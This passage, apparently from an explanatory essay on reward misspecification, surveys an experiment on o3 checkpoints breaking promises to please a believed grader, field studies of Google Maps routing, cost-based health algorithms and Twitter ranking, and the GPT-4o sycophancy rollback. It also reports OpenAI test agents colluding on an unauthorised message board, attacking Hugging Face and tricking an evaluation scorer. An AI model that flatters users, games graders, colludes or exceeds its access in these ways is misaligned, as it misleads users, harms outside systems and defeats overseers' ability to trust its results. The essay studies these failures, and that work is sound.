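Between the earlier and later checkpoints, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Belief in a grader that rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the later one.

The two parties need opposing preferences because, in preliminary tests, models that learned of one party's preference often inferred that other parties shared it. A model told only about the grader's preference might therefore follow it to please users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that other training had already made loyal to the grader, to users or to the leadership, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

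The trend was similar for harmless choices. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints became more likely over the run to adopt whichever code style they believed the grader preferred, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents presented a conflict between users and the leadership, or between either of them and European law. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

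This is relevant to the dispute between Cohen and Turner over whether trained systems represent reward at all. The earlier checkpoint's behaviour is closer to Turner's view. But the later checkpoint's choice between honesty and task completion depended heavily on what it believed about its grader, even though the training run was not designed to produce that dependence.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Other differences between the documents may also have favoured one party, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In a separate comparison using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, beliefs about the grader shifted the unmodified model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version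 trained to cheat on tests by 86.

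## Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody knows the true reward function of a commuter, a patient or a chatbot user, so field researchers can only compare the signal a company used with a second measurement of what people wanted or needed, such as a survey or a blood test. A large gap between the two suggests that something is wrong with the signal, but a small gap is less informative because both measurements may miss the same thing. But field studies can reveal failures that no experimenter anticipated.

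### Routes that drivers chose

Rawat and Rust's figure of 16 to 24% for better routes on Google Maps comes from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues at Google. "Better" here means only that recommended routes more often matched, segment for segment, the route that someone actually took.

The researchers used two weeks of trips by people who had navigation switched on, and split the trips by date into training and test sets. They compared the learned reward function with two simpler rules. One picks the route with the shortest predicted travel time, and the other adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

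| Exact matches with test trips | Fastest route | With hand-tuned penalties | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars, nine metropolitan areas | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine metropolitan areas | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The worldwide gain for cars is 6.8 percentage points, a 16% increase over the earlier figure. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters and covers only the nine areas, because the researchers had no worldwide data on these vehicles. About half of the drivers still took a different route from the one recommended, though often a similar one. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose from 69% to 72%.

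The study also provides evidence on the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. In the nine areas, a method that treats every recorded route as the best one available matched 46.8% of car trips. With the same kind of reward function, three methods that allow for random errors in slightly different ways matched between 49.9% and 50.3%, so allowing for errors helped, but their exact form made little difference.

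The reward function has 360 million parameters because it includes a separate one for every link in the road network. A neural network that scored roads only by features such as distance, surface and speed limit matched 46.3% of car trips in the nine areas, and adding the per-link parameters raised this to 50.3%. When Barnes and colleagues looked at links with very large adjustments, they found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learner gave that stretch a large bonus to cancel the penalty. The bonus improves the recommendations, but it doesn't show that drivers like that road. It corrects an error in the map, and it ended up in the reward function because that was the only part of the model the learner could change.

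Several features make this setting unusually well suited to inverse reinforcement learning. Travellers enter their destination, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer their goal. It also has a map of nearly all their options, and drivers soon experience the effects of a bad route. Google then uses the learned reward for the same task, finding routes on the same roads, so much of the ambiguity in the reward doesn't affect the results. Potential shaping, such as a bonus for entering the city centre and an equal penalty for leaving it, would matter only if a system decided where people should go or whether they should travel.

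Matching drivers' past trips doesn't necessarily make them better off. The drivers had navigation switched on, so some were probably following the app's suggestion, and a match with their route may reflect the older software's choices more than anyone's preferences. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes from the data, but they concede that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what travellers want. The trips are also evidence only about the people who made them. They can't show, for example, what parents think of a shortcut past a school, even if it suits every driver in the data.

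### Cost as a stand-in for need

Patients don't choose their medical bills the way drivers choose their routes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that used those bills to estimate how much care people needed.

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. To find these patients, many use commercial software that predicts future needs from past insurance claims. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually complete access to one widely used algorithm, including its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year. They compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic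 hospital.

The algorithm treated Black and White patients alike when judged by cost, but not when judged by health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than White patients with the same score on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

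The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted cost accurately, but cost underestimates the needs of people who receive less care when they are ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked in the top 3% when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second algorithm was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

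The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This calculation uses illnesses recorded only later, so the 46.5% measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

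Doctors made some of the final decisions, but they corrected little of the disparity. The software referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who also saw information from their medical records. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

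According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The immediate cause is unusually clear because the researchers knew what the algorithm was predicting and could change that target. The reason equally ill Black patients cost less is harder to establish. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, work and childcare, on trust in the health system, and on discrimination by doctors, but their records don't show how much each contributes.

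The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so more of their illnesses may go unrecorded, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show how much each patient would gain from the programme, though health systems assume that the sickest patients gain the most.

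### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies can ask users what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what Twitter users said they wanted with what the platform's algorithm selected. At the time of the study, the algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

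In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, without letting them see the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom people follow. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

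The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Experiments inside Twitter found that its algorithm for selecting tweets increased the time people spent on the platform. Users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly better than the most recent tweets, and rated its selection of political tweets worse. The algorithm also showed them more hostility between political groups and lowered their opinion of the other side. Users reported feeling angrier but also a little happier, so the algorithm seems to have favored tweets that provoke strong feelings in general.

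These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' account of impulses that people would rather not have, but they don't confirm it. Someone may deliberately read an infuriating tweet to find out what the other side is planning and still not want more like it.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's feed, and more happiness.

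Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how the tweets affected people's opinions of either side. Asking people what they want to see can therefore give them a more pleasant feed that also challenges them less. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply, and users did not see more from their own side. But this preference for less hostility came from the researchers, because users had scored the tied tweets equally.

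The simulated feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. With a larger pool, it might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome. This analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers had not preregistered it. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. Over time, the algorithm also influences whom people follow and what others write, so the most recent tweets are not a completely independent baseline.

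The survey answers are also limited evidence of what is good for users. They reflect more thought than clicks do, but a person who rates a tweet in isolation may not know how a month of similar tweets would affect her mood or opinions.

### A test that shared the training signal

Twitter's survey answers came from outside the ranking system. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used to train the update.

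OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

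OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

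An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest replies and 80% of flattering ones. If the thumbs data have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest reply scores

(1 − w) + 0.6w = 1 − 0.4w,

and the flattering one scores 0.8 whatever w is. The honest reply stays ahead until w reaches one half. A developer could raise w from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing which reply wins, and then reverse the result with one more small step.

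The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. In the invented example, a flattering model would also do well in such a test, with 80% approval compared with 60% for an honest one. Because OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both training and testing, any bias in them would affect both.

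Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions, even when user tests look good, and to test for sycophancy.

OpenAI gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the update was, so the size of the gap between approval and benefit is unknown. The cause is also less certain than in the health-care study, where the researchers changed the target and measured the effect. OpenAI says only that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift, and doesn't report the effect of removing those data alone. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

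OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they collected ratings before shoppers knew the outcome.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also points out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality can suit them all. This is a real difficulty, but it differs from sycophancy because a reply can please the person who receives it and still be bad for them.

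Anthropic reported in 2026 that its own chatbot, Claude, was also sycophantic, in 38% of conversations focused on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships. Willison quotes the passage on his weblog. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Nobody has a set of correct answers for either subject, so the percentages depend on someone's judgement of how to distinguish sympathy from flattery.

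### Agents that studied their scorer

ChatGPT's users did not know that their ratings would make the model flatter them, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to obtain good ratings. The question of motive arose more directly in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days, and the agents had coordinated it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

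Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an automated scorer judges their solutions. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators found that much of the activity on the message board was about passing "impossible" challenges by tricking the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and the investigators said it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

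Højmark and colleagues used impossible challenges in their experiment to separate doing the task from satisfying the scorer. Because these challenges have no solution, any pass must be an error by the scorer.

The break-in and the message board are documented, but the motive is inferred from what the agents wrote and did. Nobody reran the July incident with agents that held different beliefs about the scorer. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot but stresses that this is a personal view. A reader replies that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it. Both readings are consistent with an agent tampering with a scorer. They differ in what the agent would do if it could complete the task honestly but score higher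 by cheating.

The investigation was also narrow. Redwood Research reports that nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July and that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine those events, so the investigation's conclusion about motive may not apply to those events.

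Conclusions about the agents' motives were possible only because the agents left a readable record of their reasoning and messages. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.
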